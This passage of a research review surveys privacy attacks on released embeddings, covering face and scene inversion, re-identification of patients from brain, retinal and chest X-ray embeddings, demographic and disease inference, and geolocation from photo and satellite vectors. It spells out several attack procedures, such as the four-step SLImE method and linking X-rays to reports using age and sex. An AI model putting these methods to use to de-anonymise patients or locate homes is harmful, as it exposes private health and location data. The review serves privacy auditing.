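They counted a picture as a success if a separate face encoder rated its similarity to the original at about 0.11 or higher. False accepts and false rejections were equally common at this threshold, which is much more lenient than one that allows 1 false accept in 10,000. In Rubab and colleagues' tests, photographs of two different people had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The photographs and model versions differed, but a threshold so close to the average for strangers could accept many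 pictures of the wrong person. The 67–100% success rates would probably fall under a stricter threshold. The failures on general encoders are more convincing, because most of the pictures missed even this lenient threshold and the few that passed may have done so by chance.

A better attack might still succeed. Three of the four methods were built for face-recognition embeddings, and one of these applied a decoder trained for ArcFace to every encoder. George and colleagues warn that a failed inversion does not prove privacy.

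When Rubab and colleagues gave a general image generator the true CLIP embedding of a celebrity's photograph, the face it drew had a similarity of only 0.10–0.17 to the original, well short of a match. Yet when they used CLIP embeddings to name the celebrity, they picked the right one out of 500 names 89% of the time. The naming test used a different version of CLIP, so the comparison is not exact, but CLIP embeddings evidently can contain enough information to identify a person even when a generator can't reproduce the face from them.

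Storing several vectors per picture may reveal more than storing one. CLIP's patch tokens are separate vectors for small squares of a picture, and *TrustCLIP* (2026) describes them as easier to turn back into images than the features of other kinds of encoder.

### Describing the scene without rebuilding it

An attacker may not need a face at all. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, introduce SLImE, an attack that recovers a description of a picture from its embedding. Three of the researchers had earlier developed ALGEN, and SLImE uses the same linear map. The attack has four steps:

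1. The attacker takes a public collection of captioned photographs and breaks the captions into short tags, such as "black chair" or "track lighting".
2. The attacker trains a retriever, based on a public version of CLIP, to rank tags by how well they fit a picture's embedding.
3. Using pictures whose embeddings from the victim's encoder are known, the attacker fits a linear map from that encoder's space to the retriever's.
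4. The attacker converts the target embedding, takes the ten best tags and has a language model write captions from them.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 500 everyday photographs, using commercial encoders from Google and Cohere and two open ones, Nomic and CLIP. The attack seldom found the exact tags, and its F1 score stayed below 0.25. When they also accepted tags with similar meanings, the score rose to as much as 0.8. This comparison treated the tags the retriever chose from the original picture as the right answers. The higher score therefore shows that the linear map loses little, but it is weaker evidence that the tags describe the picture. Scores were much lower against tags from human captions.

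With 10,000 known pictures, the captions reached a ROUGE-L of nearly 50 out of 100 against captions that a language model had written from the correct tags, and between 10 and 30 against captions written by people. One leaked example is probably not enough, although Chen and colleagues take their score of above 20 with a single known picture as a sign that it is. A linear map fitted to one pair turns every embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so after rescaling, practically every picture gets the same tags. One fixed set of tags scores about 20 on ordinary photographs, so only the rise from there towards 50 comes from the target embeddings.

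In a further test, they generated a rough picture from each converted embedding and had a vision-language model list the picture's contents. The model found nearly half of the objects it had listed for the originals. It identified the type of scene more accurately, with F1 scores of roughly 0.75–0.88.

One example is a photograph of a small apartment kitchen. From the embedding, the attack returned tags such as "kitchen table" and "apartment kitchen". From the rough picture, the model listed a table, a chair, cabinets, a sink, a window and a hanging light, all of which it had also found in the original. It missed the shelves, refrigerator, microwave and sofa, and added a stove and a potted plant that were not on its list for the original. An attacker would learn what kind of home this was but could not trust the details.

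### What the surroundings give away

Surroundings can also link pictures of the same person. George and colleagues compared a photograph with one of the same person in a different setting and with a copy of the original in which they had swapped in another person's face. As they revealed more of the background, the swapped picture soon had the higher similarity score with general encoders, but the picture of the same person still scored higher with face-recognition encoders. The test exaggerates the effect, because the swapped picture kept the original's exact background, and two photographs taken in one room on different days would be less alike.

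Sony and colleagues found a similar pattern with real photographs. When they widened the crop from the face alone to include hair, ears and shoulders, OpenCLIP's true-accept rate rose from 65% to 82%, while ArcFace's fell from 99% to 33% because its developers had trained it on tightly cropped faces. An audit that uses only cropped faces, like the linear-probe test by George and colleagues, therefore leaves out some of the cues an attacker could use to identify people from embeddings of whole photographs.

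*Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets* (2023) describes searching an index of LAION-5B's public embeddings with 1,000 pictures of faces. For 728 of them, the search returned at least three valid results. Such a search compares whole pictures, so clothes and settings may have helped as well as faces.

Suppose a support group releases embeddings of its pictures, and one picture shows a person with their face turned away. If that person has posted another picture under their own name, and both show the same distinctive living room, an attacker might link the two. A uniform could reveal the person's employer, and medical equipment beside a bed could reveal an illness. A well-known companion might be easier to identify than the person the attacker is looking for, and could lead the attacker to the event where the picture was taken. None of these studies measured how often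 such inferences succeed for private individuals. Blurring faces before computing the embeddings would not prevent these inferences, because the room, clothes and equipment would still be in the picture.

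## What do medical embeddings reveal about a patient?

Scans of the inside of the body can identify a person much as a face can. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, and it was right for about 96% of pairs. Hospitals often remove the face from a head scan before sharing it, because software can reconstruct the face and match it to photographs. But in an earlier study that Bajar and colleagues cite, features of the brain still identified the right person 66–73% of the time after the face was removed.

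Those results concern the scans themselves. An embedding might lose this information, especially if the encoder learned to do something other than recognise people.

### Matching brain scans

Bajar and colleagues tested five encoders. AnatCL, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL were trained on brain scans, DINO-ViT on everyday photographs, and SAM-Med3D to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan. None was trained to identify patients, and none was trained on the test scans. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and computed one vector of 384 to 2,048 entries for each scan. Two encoders accept only flat images, so for those the researchers averaged the embeddings of 20 or 30 slices of each brain.

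The scans came from two studies that followed people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers over time. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scans each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people who made up to nine visits, between two weeks and two years apart. The researchers removed 185 of MIRIAD's 708 scans because they were back-to-back repeats from the same session, which left 523.

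They scored the similarity of two vectors z and z′ with this formula, based on a measure called the Canberra distance:

s(z, z′) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|))

Each entry adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, so small entries count as much as large ones. Suppose a released vector is (0.6, 0.1). Another scan of the same person gives (0.4, 0.1), and a stranger's scan gives (0.2, −0.1). The sum for the same person is 0.2/1.0 + 0 = 0.2, so the similarity is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The sum for the stranger is 0.4/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 1.5, so the similarity is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

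The researchers treated each scan in turn as the released one and compared it with every other scan in the same dataset. The attack succeeded if the most similar scan belonged to the same person. It needs no training. To predict sex, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and men.

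| Encoder | Matched, OASIS-2 | Matched, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 15 anatomical measurements | 75.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Random guess | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

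The paper reports a matching rate above 89% for SAM-Med3D on MIRIAD in its text, but 77.5% in its table. The higher figure may date from before the researchers removed the same-session repeats.

AnatCL revealed the most about identity, with the highest matching rate on both datasets, but had the lowest accuracy for sex. SAM-Med3D had the lowest matching rate but the second-highest accuracy for sex, so a hospital that chose it because its vectors are hard to link would still disclose the sex of most patients.

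The matching rates may differ so much because of AnatCL's training or because of the scans each model receives. AnatCL's training brings together the vectors of people with similar anatomy and similar ages, and the three anatomical descriptors that guide this training identified people almost as well on their own. But AnatCL also uses carefully prepared maps of the brain's grey matter, while SAM-Med3D receives scans with no brain-specific preparation. Bajar and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one design choice.

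MIRIAD was the easier test, partly because it has fewer people and more scans per person. When the researchers kept only two to five scans per person, AnatCL's rate on MIRIAD was almost unchanged at 99.0%, but SAM-Med3D's fell to 59.1%.

### What a match would be worth

Only someone who already has another brain scan of the same person can use this attack. That is probably a clinic, a research group, an insurer or someone who has stolen scans from one of them. They can already examine the scan they have, so a match helps them only if it adds something that scan does not show.

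Linking a patient's scan to a published embedding might tell an attacker something new about the patient. The hospital may have released diagnoses or test results with the embeddings. Inclusion in the dataset can also be revealing, a point that *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) makes about models trained on patients who share a condition. The embedding may also come from a more recent scan than the attacker's. Fourteen people in OASIS-2 developed dementia during the study, so someone with an early scan of one of them could link it to an embedding of a scan taken after the dementia began.

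The matching rates also come from very small groups. If every scan had the same small chance of matching any given stranger better than the right patient, AnatCL's 92% among 150 people would fall to about 0.4% among 10,000. If the failures all came from a few scans that are hard to match with anything, the rate would stay near 92%. The study doesn't provide enough information to tell which case is closer to the truth, so its figures are a poor guide to the matching rate in a hospital with 10,000 patients.

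The right person was also always in the group. The matching rule returns the most similar scan even if the person is absent, and Bajar and colleagues did not measure how often an attacker would accept such a false match.

Hospitals can also use a second measure, a linkability score from 0 to 1, which depends less on the size of the group. For each pair of scans from the same person, the score takes the probability that a pair with that similarity comes from one person and subtracts the probability that it comes from two different people. A pair with probabilities of 90% and 10% contributes 0.8, and negative results count as zero. The score is the average over all such pairs. On OASIS-2, it was 0.93 for AnatCL and 0.26 for SAM-Med3D. A hospital with repeated scans of its own patients can compute the score before a release. However, the result depends on the share of pairs the hospital assumes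 come from the same person, and that share is tiny in a large collection.

The 15 anatomical measurements in the table came from FreeSurfer, a program for measuring brain scans. On MIRIAD they did slightly better than every encoder, and on OASIS-2 only AnatCL and DINO-ViT beat them. So 15 brain measurements can identify people about as well as a vector of hundreds of numbers. Although the embeddings still identify people, a research group that already publishes such measurements may add little further risk of linkage by publishing vectors of the same scans.

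### The dispute over near-identical images

In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues reported that they could match patients by the embeddings of their medical images. The embeddings came from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for others to reuse. The images were retinal photographs, chest X-rays and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section.

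After further training for the matching task, Nebbia and colleagues' model ranked the right patient first for 82.3% of retinal photographs, according to *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026). Vargas Quiros and colleagues estimate that the test group had about 180 patients. The dataset had an average of 21.7 images per patient.

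Engelmann, Wagner and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2026 with *Near-identical images, not foundation models, explain purported re-identification*. A clinic may photograph one eye several times in a visit. Two such pictures share the camera, the lighting and often the angle, so a program can match them without recognising anything about the eye. Such a match would seldom help an attacker, because anyone who has a near-identical picture probably got it from the same visit's records.

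The brain study partly answers this. Bajar and colleagues dropped the same-session repeats, and the OASIS-2 scans are at least a year apart, so near-identical images cannot explain how AnatCL matched 92% of them and DINO-ViT 82%. Similar scanning conditions might still explain part of those rates, since the study did not report a test across scanners or a comparison with simple matching of the raw images. The 15 measurements also support the other half of Engelmann and colleagues' title, because they show that matching brains does not require a foundation model. The brain results may not hold for retinas or chests.

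Vargas Quiros and colleagues have stronger evidence for retinas. They trained an encoder to recognise individual eyes on 227,004 photographs from the Rotterdam Study, which has followed residents of one district since 1990. For testing, they removed near-duplicates, meaning pictures of the same part of the retina taken at the same visit with the same camera. They also searched for each picture's match only among older pictures.

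| Collection | Eyes to search | Right eye ranked first | With near-duplicates left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam Study | about 4,440 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| UK Biobank | 4,339 | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| AREDS (US eye-disease study) | about 8,510 | 97.6% | 98.3% |

Near-duplicates made almost no difference, so the anatomy in a retinal photograph is enough to identify one eye among thousands. But this encoder learned from identity labels, as face-recognition encoders do. Its success shows what an attacker could do with released photographs, but not how much identity remains in vectors from an encoder that learned to detect disease, the question Nebbia and Engelmann disagree about.

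Azizi, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 4,500 people. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common, the best network misjudged 4.4% of pairs. Error rates for pairs can make such systems seem more capable than they are, since a search through 10,000 strangers' eyes would return about 440 false matches at this rate. Cropping the pictures tightly to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, raised the error to 10.5% but did not remove the identity signal. Azizi and colleagues stress that nobody can put a name to a retinal photograph without a reference picture of the same person.

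Vargas Quiros and colleagues also consider an attack highly unlikely, because few outsiders can obtain named retinal photographs. They still give their encoder only to verified users, because it could help someone identify people in anonymized research databases.

### A change of device

*Revealing Eye-dentity* (Seibel, Brügge and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disputed question more directly, because it used frozen encoders on OCT scans. One was RETFound, which was trained on more than a million unlabelled retinal images. Developers adapt it to detect conditions such as diabetic retinopathy, according to *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). Seibel and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether two sets of vectors came from the same person.

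RETFound's embeddings of high-resolution scans ranked the right person first 78% of the time. General-purpose encoders did only slightly worse. The rate dropped substantially for lower-resolution scans and was close to chance when the two scans being compared came from different devices.

This last result matters for the most plausible attack, in which a patient visits two clinics and the attacker has scans from one of them. The clinics may well own different machines. Seibel and colleagues suggest that the vectors contain traces of both the person and the device. If so, the 78% may partly reflect the device, and the attack would fail in many real cases.

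A better method might still match patients' OCT scans across devices. A simple rotation was enough to make templates from two face-recognition models comparable, and an attacker who had scans of some patients from both machines could try to fit a similar correction. Until that is tested, it would be rash to treat a change of scanner as a protection, because the OCT result shows only that one matching method failed across devices.

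### Age, sex and race in chest X-rays

An attacker doesn't need a second scan to infer a patient's demographics. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders trained like CLIP, but on X-rays and radiologists' reports. They fitted probes to the image embeddings, using different patients for training and testing.

The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random patient with a trait higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first three columns of figures in the table are for a probe that is a small neural network. The last column is the average AUC for six diseases, which the researchers predicted without training a probe.

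| Encoder | Sex | Race | Age | Six diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| MedCLIP | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CheXzero | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| BioViL | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| BioViL-T | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Sex is easy to predict from the embeddings of all six encoders. Race is harder to predict, but a score of 0.80 is well above chance. Askari and Golnari (2026) point out in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that clinicians cannot read a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray at all.

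A publisher who checked these vectors with weaker tests would have missed much of this. A linear probe on MedCLIP scored only 0.59 for sex, while the neural network scored 0.94. For race, a method that copies the label of the most similar patients scored between 0.53 and 0.62. Sourget and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and coloured the points by sex, race and age. They saw no clear pattern, although their probes could predict all three.

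Predicting a patient's demographics and singling that patient out are different risks. Askari and Golnari measured both for the same patients. They tested the second with membership inference, which tries to work out whether a patient's X-rays helped train a diagnostic classifier. How clearly the embedding showed a patient's age, sex or race had almost no bearing on how vulnerable that patient was to membership inference. The classifier's size and length of training mattered much more. Similarly, encoders in the brain study ranked differently for identity than for sex.

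Rui Santos and colleagues argue for calm in a commentary described in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. They write that a model can predict age or sex without identifying anyone, and that linkage is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". This answers fears of accidental exposure well, but it is less reassuring about an attacker, who has the intent and may be able to get the data.

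### How demographics help with linkage

Demographics can also shorten the list of candidates. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. In their scenario, a hospital publishes X-rays but withholds the reports, and an attacker has obtained the reports without knowing which X-ray each belongs to. The attacker embeds both with a public encoder and pairs each X-ray with the most similar report.

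Using similarity alone, the best of eight encoders chose the right report for only 0.40% of X-rays, from a pool of 24,587 studies. The researchers then compared each X-ray only with reports that matched its direction of view and the patient's sex and five-year age band. They also kept only the 100 X-rays with the largest gap in similarity between the best and second-best reports.

| What the attacker used | Correct among the 100 chosen |
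|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 2% |
| Sex, age band and view alone | 25% |
| Both | 68% |
| Both, with the pool enlarged to 123,100 studies | 37% |
| Both, plus the year of the X-ray | 99% |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks because the year narrowed the candidates to a median of 24 per X-ray, and guessing uniformly at random among the candidates for the chosen X-rays would have been right about 20% of the time.

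This experiment used released images, but the attack needs only their embeddings, so it would work the same way on released vectors from the same encoder. If the hospital withheld age and sex, the attacker could try to estimate them with a probe, but wrong estimates would make the attack less accurate. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made 5% of the values of each attribute wrong, the share of correct matches fell from 68% to 41%. A probe would probably make more mistakes than that in guessing a five-year age band.

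They also tested what happens when the correct match is missing, which Bajar and colleagues did not do for brains. When they removed the correct report for half of the X-rays, 46% of the attacker's 100 most confident matches were for X-rays whose report had been removed. The best match's lead over the runner-up did not help to detect these errors. An attacker who is unsure whether a patient is in the collection should therefore distrust even a clear best match, at least when matching images to reports.

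### Reading a disease from the vector

Medical encoders learn sex and race as a by-product of training, but they are often built to capture signs of disease. A hospital that shares vectors from an encoder such as Google's CXR Foundation wants recipients to find illness in them. An insurer would use the same operation to discover a disease in an applicant that a researcher uses to study it.

Sourget and colleagues show how little this takes. For pneumonia, they embedded two phrases, "Chest pneumonia" and "Chest No Findings", and computed the similarity of each to the image's vector. If the similarities are s₁ and s₀, the estimated probability of the disease is

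p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀))

With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, for example, p is about 0.51. Several of the encoders gave nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, so the probabilities are no use as a diagnosis, but they can still rank patients by how likely they are to have a condition. With MedCLIP, the AUC was 0.92 for fluid around the lungs, 0.88 for a collapsed lung and 0.74 for pneumonia. The attacker needs the encoder's text half, which its developers published, but doesn't need labelled patient data.

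An attacker with labelled examples can also carry out the attack on embeddings from encoders that do not handle text. Askari and Golnari trained linear classifiers on vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder for radiology images, and got an average AUC of 0.77 across 14 labels on one public collection and 0.80 across 15 labels on another. These figures measure how useful the embeddings are to a hospital, and also how much someone can find out about a patient after linking the patient's name to a vector.

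A publisher could try to remove information about identity or race from the vectors, since a diagnostic classifier should not need it, but removing information about disease would defeat the purpose of the release. Patients' privacy therefore depends on the recipient not knowing whose vector is whose. This makes linking a medical embedding to a patient a much greater concern than reading a diagnosis from it. An attacker who already knows whose vectors they are does not need to link them. For instance, an employee who can see both patient names and stored vectors could screen every patient for a disease without opening any scans.

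The result would often be wrong about an individual, especially for an uncommon disease. At an AUC of 0.74, a randomly chosen healthy person scores higher than a randomly chosen sick one about a quarter of the time. Some of the signal comes from treatment. Five of the six encoders recognised a collapsed lung better when the patient had a chest drain, the tube usually used to treat it. This is a flaw for diagnosis, because the patients who most need a diagnosis have no drain yet, but an attacker can still learn from the drain that the patient was seriously ill.

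A hospital also can't easily limit a release to one disease. Someone who receives X-ray vectors for research on pneumonia can replace one word in the phrase and look for an enlarged heart. Even vectors made for a different purpose may carry some information about disease. Vargas Quiros and colleagues found weak traces of several illnesses in the vectors of their eye-recognition encoder. The strongest were of age-related macular degeneration, possibly because the damage it does to the retina helps to tell one eye from another.

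## Can an embedding give away a location?

A photograph's embedding may be enough to work out where the photo was taken, even if the publisher has removed the coordinates that cameras often store in the file. Other embeddings describe places. Google publishes its satellite and Population Dynamics embeddings with their locations attached, so the main privacy question is what they reveal about the people who live there.

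### Placing a photograph on the map

An attacker can guess where a photo was taken by finding its vector's nearest neighbour among the vectors of photos with known coordinates, then using that photo's location. This is the same matching step as in linkage. It needs no training, but it fails when distant places look alike. *GeoMetric* (Cui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows three towers with almost the same silhouette in Paris, Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

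The attacker can also divide the world map into cells, train a probe to predict the right cell, and guess the centre of the highest-scoring one. Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah (2023) point out in *GeoCLIP* that such classifiers can return only about 21,000 different locations, so the guess can be far from the true location even when the probe picks the right cell.

GeoCLIP, their own method, compares the photo with coordinates instead. They left CLIP frozen and trained two extra layers on top of it, along with a network that turns any latitude and longitude into a vector. Training makes the two vectors similar when the photo comes from that spot. With raw coordinates as input, the method placed only 0.13% of test photos within 1 km. The researchers therefore projected each coordinate pair g onto a flat map and converted it into waves:

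γ(g) = [cos(2πRg), sin(2πRg)]

R is a fixed matrix of random frequencies. Low frequencies change slowly across the map and help find the right region, while high frequencies help separate streets. With three sets of frequencies and some changes to training, the share within 1 km rose to 14.1%.

### How close the guesses get

The table shows the share of test photos that each method placed within a given distance of their true location. Im2GPS3k contains photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and GWS15k contains Google Street View images spread evenly across the world.

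| Method | Test photos | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | Im2GPS3k | 14.1% | 34.5% | 50.7% |
| Map-cell classifier on CLIP | Im2GPS3k | 11.4% | 34.3% | 49.4% |
| GeoMetric, nearest neighbour only | Im2GPS3k | 14.0% | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| GeoMetric with a model that sees the photo | Im2GPS3k | 17.1% | 41.7% | 56.2% |
| GeoCLIP | GWS15k | 0.6% | 3.1% | 16.9% |

GeoMetric's nearest-neighbour search is the best guide to what one published vector reveals, because it adds trained layers to frozen CLIP and needs only one vector per photo. GeoCLIP's scores average the predictions for ten crops of each photo, which an attacker with one vector could not compute. The fourth row also requires the photo, because a language model uses it and ten candidates from the search to pick a location. *PIGEON* (2023), a well-known system that scored 11.3%, 36.7% and 53.8% on Im2GPS3k, trains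 the encoder further, so its results do not show what ordinary CLIP vectors reveal.

With 5% of its training set, or about 236,000 photos, GeoCLIP still placed 10.8% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true location and 31.1% within 25 km, so an attacker does not need millions of geotagged photos. Knowing the city also helps: when Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues considered only coordinates within 25 km of the true location, the share placed within 1 km rose to 26%. That overstates what a real attacker would gain, because the search area was centred on the true location.

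The much lower scores on GWS15k suggest that results on Flickr photos do not carry over to photos of ordinary roads. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that many Im2GPS3k pictures show landmarks. The paper's own 525 test photos exclude famous landmarks, but Gemini-3-Flash, which was given the images themselves, still placed 25.7% of them within 1 km of the correct location.

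### Recognising the photographer instead of the place

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, checked five benchmarks of this kind and found that in four of them, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from accounts that had also supplied photos to the training set or gallery. This overlap is a flaw because photos from one account often share a camera, a style and a region, so a method can find the location by recognising the photographer.

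To measure the effect, they removed the test photographers' other pictures from the reference data for OSV-5M, a collection of street-level photos. One attack searched for the nearest neighbour among vectors from StreetCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to recognise places. The other trained a classifier to predict a photo's map cell from ordinary CLIP vectors.

| Attack | Test photographers in the reference data | 25 km | 200 km |
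|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, StreetCLIP | Yes | 21.3% | 46.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, StreetCLIP | No | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Map-cell classifier, CLIP | Yes | 7.3% | 41.6% |
| Map-cell classifier, CLIP | No | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Removing the same number of random photos hardly changed the results, so the smaller reference set does not explain the drop. The share of photos located to within 1 km was almost zero throughout, because OSV-5M keeps test photos at least 1 km from training photos.

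Nearest-neighbour search with an encoder trained for geolocation placed 18.9% of the Flickr photos in the YFCC4k set within 1 km of their true location when the gallery included other photos by the same people. Without those other photos, the figure fell to 8.3%. GeoMetric's 27.0% on YFCC4k is probably too high an estimate for photos by people with no other photos in the gallery, because Cui and colleagues used the gallery in which Jiang and colleagues found the overlap. Im2GPS3k does not have this problem, but only 198 people took its 2,997 photos.

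An attacker trying to locate an anonymous photo can exploit the same effect by adding public geotagged photos from the person they suspect took it to the gallery. In the OSV-5M test, the closest match came from the same account for 58% of photos, compared with the 32% expected if matches depended only on distance. A vector can therefore also help link a photo to an account.

Telling districts of one city apart seems to be harder. In *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to sort street views into eight parts of Greater Los Angeles. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP vectors was right 38.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% after they retrained the whole encoder. The test was easy because more than half of its views came from the same spots as training views, facing another way. An attacker who has only the vectors cannot retrain the encoder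 that produced them, but a better classifier might be right more than 38.5% of the time.

The type of encoder matters as well. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares probes for the location of landmarks, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The largest CLIP-type encoder, trained on images with captions, scored 0.73, while a larger encoder trained only on images scored 0.39. The difference is probably because captions often name places.

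All these researchers computed vectors from benchmark photos. Nobody appears to have tested a published set of photo embeddings, such as LAION's, to see how many locations it reveals.

### Finding a place from its satellite embedding

One study has tested whether satellite embeddings reveal location. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the coordinates of 284 European solar farms from published embeddings. They chose solar farms because the panels look much the same everywhere, and they kept farms within 25 km of each other together in either the training set or the test set.

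Ridge regression predicted locations from AlphaEarth vectors with an average error of 180 km. The error was 236–257 km with vectors from Tessera, a similar encoder, and 381–392 km with raw satellite measurements. AlphaEarth may do better because its training included reconstructing climate records and elevation, which vary from region to region.

Random guesses missed by 1,350 km, which is a weak baseline because 81% of the farms are in Spain and always guessing the middle of Spain would easily beat it. Results for countries left out of training are more informative. AlphaEarth's average error was 157–189 km for the United Kingdom, depending on the type of model, and 884–1,515 km for Romania, which had only two farms in the test.

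A much simpler attack, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, could be far more precise. If a household survey withholds its coordinates but publishes the AlphaEarth vector for each home, an attacker could search for that vector in Google's public map, which gives one for every 10-metre square. Averaging the vectors over a village would make the search harder, but a publisher should assume that an unaltered vector reveals which square the home is in.

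### Predicting health and income from place embeddings

*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEarth vectors to predict neighbourhood statistics in six US metropolitan areas. The study averaged the vectors over each neighbourhood, trained models on 80% of the neighbourhoods and tested them on the rest.

| Neighbourhood statistic | R² |
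|---|---|
| Share driving alone to work | 0.74 |
| Share commuting by public transport | 0.72 |
| Obesity rate | 0.69 |
| Share with no leisure-time exercise | 0.63 |
| Violent crime rate (log scale) | 0.48 |
| Median household income (log scale) | 0.44 |
| Share cycling to work | 0.16 |

The neighbourhoods were split at random into training and test sets, so a test neighbourhood could lie next to a training one, which makes prediction easier. Accuracy also varied by city. With a separate model for each city, the R² for income predictions was 0.66 in Seattle and 0.47 in Chicago.

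Some of this signal may come from the neighbourhood's location alone. *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization* (2025) reports an R² of 0.55 for predicting US median income from embeddings computed only from coordinates, though it used a different test.

Other studies have had less success. *AEF-Econ* (2026) reviews several and concludes that linear probes on AlphaEarth vectors do far worse on social and economic measures than on physical ones. Researchers estimating population in 18 cities, for instance, had to add data on shops and other points of interest to get useful results. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (Pettersson and Daoud, 2025) covers sub-Saharan Africa, and *AEF-Econ* describes its results as unstable from region to region. In *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global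 Health Resilience* (2026), adding the vectors to a model of childhood respiratory infections in 11 countries raised its R² only from 0.157 to 0.206.

Google's Population Dynamics embeddings draw more directly on people's behaviour, although *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) also lists maps, weather and air quality as inputs. Google tested the embeddings on 21 health measures, including high cholesterol, stroke and binge drinking, and six social and economic measures, including income, unemployment and poverty.

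*Earth AI* (2025) explains that for each postal area, Google counts searches for the 500 most popular topics that people searched for at least 20 times. This keeps out rare searches that might point to one person. Requiring searches from 20 different people would protect privacy better, since one patient can search for the same illness 20 times.

### Why an area's average says little about a resident

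A model can predict a neighbourhood's obesity rate well and still reveal almost nothing about whether a particular resident is obese, because most of the variation is between people in the same neighbourhood. If p̄ is the overall rate and Var(p) is the variance of the rates across neighbourhoods of equal size, then the share of individual variation that lies between neighbourhoods is

Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

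Suppose 30% of adults are obese and neighbourhood rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Differences between neighbourhoods then account for 0.07² / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.3%, of the variation between individuals. A model with an R² of 0.69 for neighbourhoods would explain only about 1.6% of the variation between individuals. The best guess about any given resident is "not obese" whether the neighbourhood's rate is 23% or 37%.

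Such predictions can still harm residents, because an insurer can raise prices across a neighbourhood without knowing who is ill. In the United States, the insurer could usually look up official statistics instead, so embeddings add more information in countries where those statistics are missing or out of date.

An area's average is closer to the values for individual residents when the area is smaller. Gong and colleagues predicted income for census block groups, which usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents. In a hamlet of five houses, an accurate average would reveal a good deal about each household, and for a single house it would be that household's own value. The average is also close to individual values where nearly everyone is alike. The study of climate-sensitive diseases covered much larger areas, with a single vector for each of 35 countries, and these vectors did not improve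 predictions of stunted growth in children.

An AlphaEarth square is small enough to fall within one property. A model trained on neighbourhood health averages will return an estimate for a single house, but nobody has shown that the estimate describes the people inside. Physical features are a more realistic target for an attacker. If a farm has one owner, an estimate of its crop yield also reveals something about that person's income, and Gong and colleagues cite work that estimates yields from AlphaEarth vectors. Google publishes a vector for each year, so an attacker could also look for changes, such as cleared land or a new building.

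### Searching the map for a kind of place

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to break AlphaEarth and Tessera vectors into parts that people can interpret. A sparse autoencoder converts a vector e into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the vector from it:

z = S(We + b), ê = Dz + c

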